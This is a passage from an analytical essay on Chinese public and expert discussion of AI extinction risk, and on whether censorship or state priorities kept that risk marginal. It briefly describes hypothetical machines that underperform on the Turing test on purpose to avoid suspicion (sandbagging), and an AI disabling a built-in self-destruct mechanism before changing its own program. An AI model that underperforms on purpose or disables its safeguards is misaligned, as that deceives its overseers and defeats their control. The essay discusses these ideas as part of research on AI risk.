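Much of the early material was foreign. The cover of the Chinese edition of *The Singularity Is Near*, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, gave 2045 as the year when computers would surpass human intelligence. In 2015 CITIC Press published a translation of *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a machine far more capable than people could, without malice, wipe them out while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

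That February, a translation of a long essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban spread widely on WeChat. William Yang Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a rebuttal called *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") for the magazine of the China Computer Federation. He reported that many readers were asking whether AI had advanced so far that people could only wait to die.

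Wang replied that Kurzweil's singularity was not a scientific theory, because it had no precise mathematical statement, testable measure or repeatable experiments. Wang spent much of the article attacking Kurzweil's credentials and his sale of longevity pills, and the rest describing what AI could not yet do. Speech recognition failed on strong regional accents, translation from Chinese to English was poor, and computers could not explain what "buy" means in a sentence about buying a car. Wang quoted a professor's joke that the robots would run out of battery in 20 minutes, and saw no need for people to worry about their safety.

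These are good reasons to distrust a date such as 2045, but they don't show that a machine more capable than people would be safe. The list of failings applied only to the AI of 2015, and machine translation between Chinese and English improved greatly within a few years.

Hawking gave a video speech in April 2017 to GMIC, a technology conference in Beijing. The science website The Intellectual (2017) published the full text in English and Chinese. Hawking saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he thought computers could in theory overtake people. Such an AI could redesign itself faster and faster, while humans would be limited by slow biological evolution. It might also develop a will that conflicted with theirs. He called loss of control over superintelligence the main long-term concern, and said that existing tools for steering AI, such as reinforcement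 learning (training by reward), were inadequate.

The Chinese version of Hawking's warning was weaker in one place and stronger in another. The English transcript has "days topic outcomes", apparently a mishearing of "dystopic outcomes", and in the translation he asks only whether today's topic could become reality. Hawking suggested that "we should all stop for a moment" and focus research on AI's benefits to society, but in the Chinese text he suggests that scientific research itself should pause.

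The usual Chinese label for such warnings, "AI threat theory", also covered other dangers. Zhu Yehua (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Views polarise on whether AI will threaten humanity"), presented Hawking and Elon Musk as leading believers in the threat. But the Hawking quotation was about automation spreading unemployment to the middle classes, and the article opened with Kai-Fu Lee's column on jobs and global power. In one of the replies, Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University said AlphaGo was an advance in AI for particular tasks and that strong AI was still far off. A count of articles on the "AI threat" would therefore include warnings about job loss as well as extinction.

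Foreign influence remained strong in later writing. About 59% of the WeChat articles on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied cited an American source, and the articles cited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics more often than any other principles.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the scientists

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was among the bluntest Chinese critics of AI. In April 2015 he told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2015) that AI and biological engineering were the two most dangerous things humans were doing. He said weak AI might take decades to become strong AI, but forecasts of the time from strong AI to superintelligence ranged from two years to thirty. If people lost control, he said, they would begin to lose it with strong AI and lose it completely with superintelligence.

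A common objection was that AI only imitates people, and an imitation cannot surpass the original. Jiang answered that no theorem prevents a creation from surpassing its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. Jay Lee, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, objected instead that software does not think for itself, so AI can learn only within the limits of its program.

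Chen Zifu, a doctoral student with a computing background, said that human decisions are hard to reduce to an algorithm because they involve feeling and will as well as knowledge. Chen thought Google's simulation of up to a million neurons might not even match a cat. Yet Chen found it frightening that nobody could know what machines would learn from human knowledge, or what values they would form.

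Jiang gave an example from a board game. A program on his computer learned from experts' games online and had cut his winning rate to below 20%. He then found a move from the Ming dynasty that was missing from its database, and his rate rose to 70%. A programmer could have instructed the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it, but Jiang said it would be terrifying if the program ever came up with that rule by itself.

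He admitted that there was no evidence of this yet, but feared that people would notice too late. To avoid suspicion, rebellious machines would agree never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person in conversation. AI safety researchers now call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

Jiang repeated the warning on 8 July 2017, at a public debate in Shanghai with an audience of more than 300. According to Wenhui Bao's record of the debate, he said that AI experts promised new jobs would replace the old ones, but also said AI could eventually do more than 90% of jobs. He asked whether the new jobs were part of that 90%. He warned that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that in the end AI might even destroy humanity, but he did not explain how unemployment would lead to extinction.

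Lin Longnian, a brain scientist at East China Normal University, replied that it was 50–50 whether humans would destroy the machines or the machines would destroy humans. Jiang asked why anyone would build such machines in that case, and said that some technologies had to be stopped at the source. Lin answered that American and British scientists would carry on, and that a country that stopped would fall behind and be beaten, as China had been a century earlier.

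Jiang largely conceded, agreeing that others would build AI if China did not. He compared AI with the atomic bomb, which Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to develop and later wanted to ban. He called AI a controversial technology that China now had no choice but to develop. He said that if China built military AI, it should do so in the spirit of its early nuclear weapons and satellite programme.

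In this exchange, a call for restraint gave way to concern about national rivalry, but Lin and Jiang still discussed extinction. Lin raised the rivalry only after giving even odds on which side would destroy the other. It changed Jiang's view of what China should do, but not his view of the danger.

Jiang went on to ask why people would raise a tiger until it was ready to eat them, telling themselves it was still small. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, said that while a risk was small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether a technology was feasible.

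### Whether danger requires consciousness

Wei did suggest one limit, a law on AI like the laws on cloning, and thought researchers might have to slow down once they could simulate human consciousness. Lin disagreed, expecting every country to invest heavily in conscious robots.

An engineer then asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told an audience in Beijing two days earlier that organic humans would gradually come to an end. The chair, the sociologist Yu Hai, replied that Harari accepted that machines had intelligence but no consciousness, so his prediction made no sense unless he was secretly assuming that they would become conscious (Wenhui Bao, 2017).

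Yu's argument works only if an unconscious machine cannot be dangerous. Viruses kill people without being conscious, and a machine that competently pursued the wrong goal could do the same. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Hawking's point about machines that redesign themselves depends on the machine being conscious.

Other sceptics relied on the same assumption. At a 2018 public lecture published by the Chinese science series SELF (2018), a listener asked whether a sufficiently complex internet could become self-aware. The speaker, Liu Feng, said that connecting lines and nodes was not enough to produce consciousness. He compared some of the worries to those of the man of Qi in a Chinese proverb, who feared that the sky would fall.

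*"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How 'strong AI' will change the world") also distinguished tools from minds. It described AlphaGo as a tool that could get out of control only in the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can. It gave more weight to the risk that a few people could use such technology to damage the freedom and dignity of everyone else.

### Whether anyone should build strong AI

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay on strong AI in the China Computer Federation's magazine. He argued that mainstream AI research had never aimed at strong AI, and that serious researchers should not pursue it even if it were possible. This was a much stronger position than calling the danger remote, because it would still apply if strong AI became feasible.

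Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published a reply in the next issue. He had been writing about machines that might surpass people since at least January 2015, when he asked in a newspaper whether humans could build a "superbrain". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* summarises that earlier article, in which Huang saw no fundamental barrier to imitating the brain, physically or in software. He thought the resulting machines could run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and would let humanity join a more magnificent stage of evolution. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic, and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

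Ding devoted all of *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao separated near-term worries, including unemployment and AI weapons, from superintelligence, which he regarded as an existential risk. He wanted energy to be so plentiful that people and machines would not have to compete for it. He also wanted each AI system to contain a kind of bomb that would destroy the system if it tried to change its own program, and he called for a new world politics based on the classical Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

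An obvious weakness of the bomb is that a system more intelligent than its designers might disable it first. Even with plentiful energy, there would still be other things to fight over, such as land and materials. Zhao kept writing on the subject, and the Commercial Press in Beijing published his book on AI in 2022. Xuejian Zhou reviewed it in English in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

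Some writers doubted that humans had a special right to stay in charge. Cheng (2019) wrote in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations* that human supremacy is not self-evident. Cheng suggested that people could avoid being overtaken and eliminated by robots by evolving further, living in parallel with machines or merging with them. Lin (2018) quoted the science fiction writer Liu Cixin, who asked whether it would even be new for humans to be ruled by something they had created.

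In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* (2021), Yuan made a Marxist argument that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on how society organises production. This argument can explain why an employer might use AI against workers, but it does not address loss of control, because people would then no longer be deciding how to use the system.

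### Principles and technical research

Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. That seems about right for research and policy, though Huang and Jiang were already debating superhuman machines in newspapers in 2015.

The argument was also known in official circles. In his 2018 lecture to legislators, Tan described a "devil camp" that saw AI as a major threat to humans. A think tank's white paper on AI security, partly translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mentioned Hawking and Musk. These passing references don't show that anyone in those circles found the argument convincing.

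The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 were more definite. Under the heading "Long-term Planning", they encourage continuing research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and call for strategic designs to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. The principles were voluntary and set no limit on building such systems, but research institutions, universities and leading companies had worked on them together.

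*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), whose seven authors included Huang and Gao Wen, warned that humans might face significant security risks once strong AI arrived. It attributed these risks to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. It said developers should assess each system's abilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly constrain its basic values during the research stage. It cited Bostrom's book and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential American paper from 2016. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the project that included this work.

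*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* criticises the 2021 paper as meandering and conceptually confused. In one place, "consciousness" seems to mean the ability to learn as efficiently as people do, which the scientists want AI to have, but elsewhere it is what lets a machine escape control. The scientists also recommend evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values, but in the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult. The 2021 paper is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists had raised the problem, but it offers little reason to think they could solve it.

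Other scientists used "loss of control" to mean something less dramatic. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks are hard to control, and he stressed the dangers of biased algorithms and deepfakes. A search for the phrase would find this speech alongside warnings about extinction.

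### The 2021 survey on strong AI

All these writers had chosen to discuss the subject. Zeng and Sun asked a larger group about it between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Zeng Yi led an AI ethics research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was one of the most prolific writers on the topic on WeChat.

The researchers posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it with friends and groups on WeChat. They also invited 63 experts, all with fellowships or similar honours, through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional associations. After excluding 17 invalid forms, they had 1,032 responses. AI scholars made up 14.15% of the respondents, people in AI research and development 14.73%, other natural scientists 27.33%, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences 5.33%. The remaining 38.47% had other occupations.

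| Statement | All respondents | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | about 69% | 75.81% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |

The experts were slightly more likely than the whole group to see an existential risk and to favour development. These differences mean little, since a gap of under four percentage points among about 60 people is only two or three answers. Among all respondents, people outside the AI field were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64%, but there were only about 55 of them.

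Most respondents thought strong AI was possible but did not expect it before 2050. The most common choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. Since "after 2120" has no upper limit, this means that 89% thought strong AI would arrive at some point, not necessarily by about 2120.

Respondents also described the risks of strong AI in their own words. They most often mentioned problems caused by its uncontrollability, including the fear that it would challenge or even destroy humanity. Unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, and unfairness were also common worries. Some wrote of enslavement, replacement or "machine tyranny". Zeng and Sun do not give counts for these answers, so it is impossible to tell how much more often uncontrollability came up than unemployment.

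### Seeing an existential risk and favouring development

The percentages for risk and development add up to 145.54%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45.54% of them must have said that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed. That minimum is about two-thirds of those who saw a risk.

Timing may explain part of this. Someone who expects strong AI in 2070 can favour research in 2021 and assume that scientists will deal with the danger before then. Zeng and Sun warned against relying on that assumption, because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready in time.

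Respondents also expected large benefits. Asked to describe them, 73.06% named at least one, most often higher productivity from machines that would replace or enhance human abilities. Another 3.97% said there were no benefits, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms outweighed them, and 22.97% did not answer. Experts with honours hoped that strong AI would help prevent natural disasters and explore the universe. A person could reasonably accept a small chance of catastrophe for such gains, and the question on existential risk did not cover how likely a catastrophe was.

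Many people must also have believed that humans could keep the danger under control. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% thought both that strong AI posed an existential risk and that it could live in harmony with people. Some wrote that harmony would depend mainly on humans. This is hard to reconcile with uncontrollability being the most common worry, unless they thought good design could prevent loss of control.

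These explanations are consistent with the answers, but the questionnaire did not ask people to reconcile their views. Some may not have thought much about how their answers fitted together.

### How much weight the survey can bear

The respondents chose to take part, and more than half worked in AI or another natural science. People in AI were less likely to see an existential risk, so their large share of the sample probably lowered the overall figure. The mix of respondents probably also raised the level of support for development, which was stronger among AI professionals and natural scientists. The effect of self-selection is harder to guess, because people excited about strong AI and people worried about it are both likely to open a questionnaire on the subject.

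The question was also conditional, so people could answer yes while believing that strong AI would never exist. Zeng and Sun's list of definitions left out "existential risk", so some respondents may have been thinking of extinction and others of serious harm to human livelihoods.

Zeng and Sun published the results only in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The answers are still valuable because people gave them before the subject became fashionable. But the survey could not have influenced Chinese discussion before 2023, and it is not an example of that discussion.

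### Raising the danger without a prompt

Even the open-ended question told respondents to think about strong AI and its risks, so the answers show that controlling strong AI was their main worry about it, but not whether control was also their main worry about AI in general. Asking what worried them about AI before mentioning strong AI would have been a better test of how readily control came to mind.

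When people wrote about AI ethics on WeChat, unprompted by a survey, the broad category that includes threats to the human race made up only about a tenth of the recorded concerns. That figure cannot be compared directly with the survey's 68%, which is a share of people rather than of concerns. But one would expect a large gap if many people accepted the danger and few thought of it first.

After Hawking's 2017 speech on superintelligence and the end of the human race, the host read out eight questions from Chinese scientists, entrepreneurs, investors and Weibo users. Kai-Fu Lee remarked that Hawking often talked about restraining AI, and asked how to restrain the internet giants that profit from people's data. Others asked about the soul, aliens and what to read. The musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked about human extinction but didn't mention AI, and Hawking's answer listed dangers such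 as war, disease and climate change.

None of the eight asked how to keep control of a superintelligent machine. The organisers may have chosen the questions, and some of the questioners may have written theirs before hearing the speech. Hawking returned to the subject when a Weibo user asked what would drive the next revolution. He named computer science, including AI, and added that people must make sure AI does not end up controlling them.

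## Censorship as an explanation

In April 2017 Hawking warned a Beijing conference about superintelligent machines, and a Chinese website printed the whole speech. A month later the authorities banned live coverage of a Go match between a computer and the Chinese champion. The publication of the speech suggests that censors were not suppressing talk of dangerous AI, so they may have had another reason for the ban.

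### How content controls work

Party and state agencies send instructions to news outlets, websites and social media companies almost every day. Most of these directives restrict coverage, for instance by requiring editors to delete an article, send no reporter or close the comments. Others order them to republish official copy, which is a form of opinion guidance. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018) found that nearly a third of the leaked directives it analysed told editors to play a story down. In January 2017, for example, news apps had to keep the American presidential inauguration off their front screens. Readers are less likely to notice or resent playing a story down than deleting it.

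Some orders cover users' posts as well as news reports. China Digital Times, a US-based website that publishes leaked directives, reported that in September 2021 the authorities banned reporting on a lawsuit against a man named Zhu Jun and issued a separate "censorship standard" against any content about the case.

Companies do much of the enforcement, because the state holds them responsible for what their users write and can fine them or shut them down. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, reported that individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. In March 2018 the authorities suspended Zhihu's app for a week over lax supervision, according to China Digital Times' *Minireview* (2019). Such penalties give companies good reason to delete anything doubtful.

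Censors can block a post before publication or remove it afterward. To find out how often each happens, King, Pan and Roberts (2014, *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*) submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese sites. The sites held 40% of the posts for review and never published 63% of those, so review stopped about a quarter of all the posts. The posts were about protests and government policies, and the rate for essays on AI may have been much lower. When a site publishes a post immediately, a censor may still read it and take it down, usually within 24 hours. People did most of this reading at the time of the study, but by 2026 powerful AI systems were helping (Law, 2026, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*).

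Self-censorship is harder to measure because it leaves nothing to count. People in the business told King and colleagues that they were unsure what the government required. The researchers suggest that this uncertainty can help the authorities, since people keep further from a limit when they are unsure where it is. There are also fewer reporters to test the limits. Freedom House cites a count of 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, 58% fewer than in 2011.

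### What censors deleted

For their 2013 study, King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them, and then checked repeatedly whether they were still online. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. The researchers found 87 sudden surges in the number of posts on a topic and identified the event behind each. They then took the percentage of posts deleted during a surge and subtracted the percentage deleted at quieter times.

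When the event involved a protest, or someone known for organising protests, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. It was −1 for government policies and −4 for other news, so surges of interest in those subjects did not lead to more deletion. Censors removed posts about protests whether the writers supported or attacked the government, and they left much harsh criticism of officials online. They also removed pornography and criticism of censorship itself.

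One of the heavily censored events was a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it drew crowds to the shops. An essay about machines destroying humanity in 2070 does not draw crowds, so on this theory censors had no reason to delete it. If such essays had led people to gather outside an AI laboratory, censors would probably have deleted posts on both sides.

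Between April and July 2013, King and colleagues tested the theory by submitting posts they had written themselves. They randomly assigned the posts to accounts, so differences between users could not explain the results. Posts about protest events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference.

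Other evidence suggests a broader range of targets. The experiment showed that the earlier study had missed every post stopped by review before publication. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective action theory with the researcher Tai's view that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Neither theory easily explains some of the censorship in 2017. Fifteen of that year's 43 leaked directives restricted coverage of health and safety, including pollution and child abuse. In June, under apparent pressure from the internet regulator, companies closed about 80 accounts that carried celebrity gossip and other entertainment news, according to Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2017). King and colleagues collected their data in 2011 and 2013, before almost any Chinese writing on AI ethics existed.

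Job loss and state surveillance were politically riskier subjects than extinction, whether censors cared more about preventing collective action or protecting the party's legitimacy. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, and criticism of surveillance can turn into criticism of the party. Speculation about superintelligence carried neither danger. If censorship affected which AI risks people discussed, it should have shifted discussion toward extinction. Censorship may better explain why general AI coverage contained little criticism of any kind.

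### What a ban on AI doom would have left behind

Books about AI destroying humanity were available in China, and people debated the subject in public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was among the works that WeChat authors often cited, according to Mao and Shi-Kupfer, and Zhihu users illustrated their fears with *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. If the authorities had banned the subject, one would expect such books to be missing and nobody to raise it on forums. One would also expect directives naming the subject and deleted posts.

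The response to the coronavirus is an example of how the authorities control a frightening subject. From the first week of January 2020, the internet regulator told news websites to use only material the government had published, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China’s Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*.

An English-language search for leaked directives about AI risk found none. This was a single search, but the result has some value because the collection of leaks is large. China Digital Times had gathered over 2,700 directives issued between 2004 and 2017, according to testimony published by USCC, a US congressional commission on China. A long campaign to censor discussion of AI doom would probably have left a few examples.

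A single order could easily have escaped notice. Whistle-blowers leaked 341 directives in 2013–14 but only 43 in 2017. The founder of China Digital Times thinks the authorities were still issuing as many, but leaking had become more dangerous. Leakers also choose what seems worth the risk, and an order about an essay on robots might not seem worth it. Officials sometimes give instructions orally, so the leaked wording may be inexact, according to China Digital Times' *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025). Angeli Datt of Freedom House told VOA (2021) that the leaks are helpful because "so much censorship is unknown".

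The search did not cover collections of deleted posts. China Digital Times archives deleted Weibo posts, and the University of Hong Kong's WeChatscope project tracks deletions from 4,000 WeChat public accounts. WeChatscope's researchers found that the birth of the first gene-edited babies was among the most censored topics on WeChat in 2018, so a scientific controversy could attract censors. The most direct test of whether censors singled out existential risk would be to search these archives for "strong AI", "superintelligence" and "human extinction", and compare the deletion rates with those for privacy and layoffs.

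### Could deleted posts have changed the counts?

Text studies count what stayed online. If censors removed the same proportion of posts about every AI risk, the totals would be too low but each risk's share would be right. Deletion would distort the comparison between risks only if censors removed a larger proportion of posts about some risks than about others.

The WeChat figures give a rough idea of how uneven censorship would have to be. Privacy made up 16.5% of the recorded concerns and humanity 10.3%. If authors had originally raised both equally often and censors had left the writing on privacy alone, censors would have had to remove about 38% of the writing on humanity (1 − 10.3 ÷ 16.5). In the 2011 data, the deletion rate during surges of posts about protests averaged roughly 30% (the 27-point difference plus a normal rate of 3–5%). It is hard to believe that censors deleted philosophical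 essays about AI at a higher rate than posts about protests.

Self-censorship could have produced the same gap without any deletions. But authors would have had to be more nervous about writing on superintelligence than on privacy, and the known penalties gave them little reason to be.

Takeover fears faded on Zhihu after 2017, and censorship fits this change better, at least in its timing. From October 2017, people had to register under their real names to comment online, and the managers of online groups had to police what members posted. Zhihu's suspension followed five months later. Stricter moderation could have discouraged many kinds of new posts.

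If censors had purged frightening posts about AI, they should have removed the old ones too, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer's searches, which ran to the end of 2020, still found them. People writing under their real names would also have had more reason to avoid writing about politics than about robots.

### The ban on Ke Jie's match

The best-known case of Chinese censors interfering with an AI story is Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo. The three games were played in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, between 23 and 27 May 2017. The Chinese Go Association and the provincial sports bureau co-sponsored the event with Google, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). A Shanghai streaming company had already sent staff to the venue, but called them back when it received the censors' ban on 19 May.

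IBTimes UK's *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion* quotes a notice leaked online: "no website, without exception, may carry a live stream". Sites that had announced a stream had to withdraw it. The ban also covered live text commentary, photographs, posts from public accounts and push notifications.

Quartz could not establish where the notice came from, but three Chinese journalists told its reporters they had received oral orders not to broadcast the match live. One said his publication was not to mention Google at all. Another could mention Google but not write about its products.

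The authorities did not keep the result secret. Mcdonald (2017) found in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* that newspapers and websites reported Ke's defeat in the first game, but briefly and without naming Google. There was no television coverage, although scores of reporters attended Ke's press conference. Two days later, a Reuters report in Fortune (2017) described wide coverage in local news outlets and on social media. Several streaming sites, including Bilibili, got around the ban by copying the moves onto their own boards during the game.

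Viewers complained on Weibo about the blackout. One felt terrible about missing "such a historic moment", according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017). Another asked whether politics had become so dangerous that nobody could cover a popular event. A third, quoted by Quartz, didn't understand why a game held in China could not be broadcast there. None of the three suggested the government was hiding how powerful AI had become.

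Wang Sicong, the outspoken son of a property magnate, mocked Ke on Weibo for having been cocky when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Sixth Tone quoted the post but noted that it had since been deleted. Wang may have deleted it himself, or a censor may have removed it. Researchers who study deleted posts often can't tell which happened.

Journalists suggested two motives for the ban. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* attributes it to national embarrassment, as the government apparently feared that a heavy defeat would hurt Chinese pride in a game invented there. This would explain why people in China could watch the 2016 match live, since the loser was South Korean. According to Google, 60 million people in China watched that match online. In November 2017, censors also issued instructions about a Chinese defeat at a table tennis tournament in Germany,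 according to China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2017). But embarrassment doesn't explain why a newspaper could report that Ke had lost but not whose program had won.

Hostility to Google easily explains the censorship. The company had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring results. Official instructions from that year, quoted by HuffPost, banned "discussions or investigations on the Google topic". Google's victory in Wuzhen was good publicity for a company whose main services China blocked, and Freedom House mentions speculation that officials wanted to lower Google's profile.

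The 2016 match doesn't fit this explanation well, because Google owned AlphaGo then too. Perhaps the authorities objected more to a Google event held in China. If so, it is unclear why sports officials had agreed to sponsor it, though another part of the government may have overruled them.

Fear of AI is the weakest of the three explanations. Censors worried about machines surpassing people would have had good reason to suppress the 2016 match and to stop newspapers from reporting Ke's defeat, but no reason to care whether an article named Google. The subject also didn't become taboo. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Chinese magazine, recalled that Ke had represented humanity against AlphaGo and lost every game, and that many people outside the Go world first heard of him through the match.

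The government never gave a reason for the censorship, but the evidence favours hostility to Google, perhaps combined with worry about national pride. The strongest evidence is that the journalists' accounts of their orders match what Mcdonald saw in the newspapers, where Google's name was missing.

### A risk without campaigners

Even if censors deleted nothing about extinction, censorship could also have reduced attention to it by discouraging people from forming groups to campaign on the subject. Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied 395 WeChat articles and found one environmental NGO among the writers, but no NGO focused on AI governance. The category that included NGOs, religious bodies and local science associations accounted for only 4.3% of the articles, or about 17.

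King and colleagues describe the case of Chen Fei, who founded an environmental group in the mid-2000s with more than 400 registered members. The group created China's first "no-plastic-bag village", and its work eventually led to legislation. The central government supported Chen. But when people on a local website in Wenzhou supported him over a lottery to fund environmental protection, censors deleted all their posts, probably because he had a record of organising people. Anyone starting a movement against superintelligence would have had less official support than Chen, since the state wanted AI to advance.

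The risk of extinction may need organised campaigners to keep it in public discussion more than other AI risks do, because it had no victims who could complain, as delivery riders could, and no new scandals to draw attention to it. In China, the people who kept raising it over the years were largely academics such as Zeng Yi and Zhao Tingyang. They worked at state institutions, where they could publish papers and draft principles but would have found it hard to organise petitions or protests.

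The lack of NGOs cannot be the whole explanation, because privacy and bias also had no specialised AI group behind them on WeChat and still received more attention than humanity's future. Companies partly filled the gap. Tencent's research institute published more of the WeChat articles than any other account, and from 2017 it introduced Chinese readers to foreign ethical principles and regulations, especially European ones. Tencent had a commercial reason to follow rules on privacy and liability closely, since they affect its products directly, but it had no such reason to write about extinction.

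The environmental movement also shows that Chinese campaigners could form groups and sometimes win. No similar group formed for AI, perhaps because too few people cared enough to start one. A research and advisory group was certainly possible by 2023, when Concordia AI was publishing reports on AI safety from Beijing.

A comparison with Taiwan, where people write in Chinese and can form campaign groups freely, could help to separate a lack of freedom from a lack of interest. If extinction received as small a share of Taiwanese writing on AI risks between 2014 and 2022 as it did on the mainland, the restrictions on mainland groups would explain very little.

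## Official development priorities as an explanation

Censors deal mainly with what people have already written, but officials can also influence what people choose to write about by deciding which subjects bring funding, promotion and publicity. If official priorities explain why extinction received little attention, Chinese writing on AI should have focused on the benefits and dangers that officials listed, especially in outlets close to the state, and that focus should have shifted when the list changed.

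### The 2017 plan

The State Council finished its AI plan on 8 July 2017, the day of the Shanghai debate at which Jiang Xiaoyuan warned that AI might destroy humanity, and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | In step with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and uses | The world's primary AI innovation centre |
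| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security | More complete laws and norms |

Ding estimated that meeting the 2020 target would require the core AI industry to grow tenfold in three years. Superiors could hold a minister or mayor to figures like this. The targets included no figure for safety, so officials could neglect it more easily.

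The State Council justified the plan largely by international competition and economic growth. It admitted that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Chinese executives and scientists had been saying much the same since AlphaGo.

In one paragraph of the plan's opening survey, the State Council warned that AI might change the structure of employment, affect "legal and social theories", violate personal privacy and create difficulties in international relations, among "other problems". It wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way, and later in the plan it told officials to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Jobs, privacy and international rivalry are therefore all prominent in the plan, but it does not list extinction as a problem.

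The drafters came closest to addressing loss of control when they promised to study "robot alienation" as a problem shared by all countries. They mentioned it in passing and did not explain it. In Marxist theory, alienation can mean that something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase may refer to robots turning on their makers.

In a short section of the plan called "Public opinion guidance", the State Council also told officials to use traditional and new media to publicise progress in AI and "let the healthy development of AI become a consensus in all of society". Officials were to guide opinion promptly when AI raised social, theoretical or legal challenges. These instructions gave editors a reason to print more good news about AI, but did not forbid bad news. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council told officials to take AI's safety risks seriously.

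### What national leaders heard in 2018

On 26 October 2018, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI, according to CCAS's *China-Internal*. On 31 October, another scientist, Gao Wen, lectured the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on the same subject.

Tan included "loss of control over security" among the social problems AI might cause, alongside loss of privacy and of moral standards. But Tan called it a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people, and said such ideas harmed the development of AI. Tan wanted more popular science, partly to "eliminate the public's misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

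This is the most direct evidence that someone advising national leaders wanted less talk of a machine takeover. But Tan was just as critical of excessive optimism, complaining that local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI after AlphaGo's victory. The lecture was only advice, and it does not show that any official acted on it.

The public account of the Politburo session, translated by DigiChina, summarises Xi Jinping's speech but does not record what Gao said. Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition. He spoke at length about industry, research and public services, and briefly about analysing and preventing potential risks so that AI would be "secure, reliable, and controllable". Such sessions also send signals to lower officials. A city official who read the account would have learned that the leadership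 wanted more AI and that cadres at every level should increase policy support for it.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Tan used it in the last sense when he called for an "independent and controllable" AI industry that would not suffer as ZTE had when the United States cut off its supplies. The word's frequent use in these documents is therefore poor evidence that officials feared AI might escape human control.

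### The ethics documents of 2019–2021

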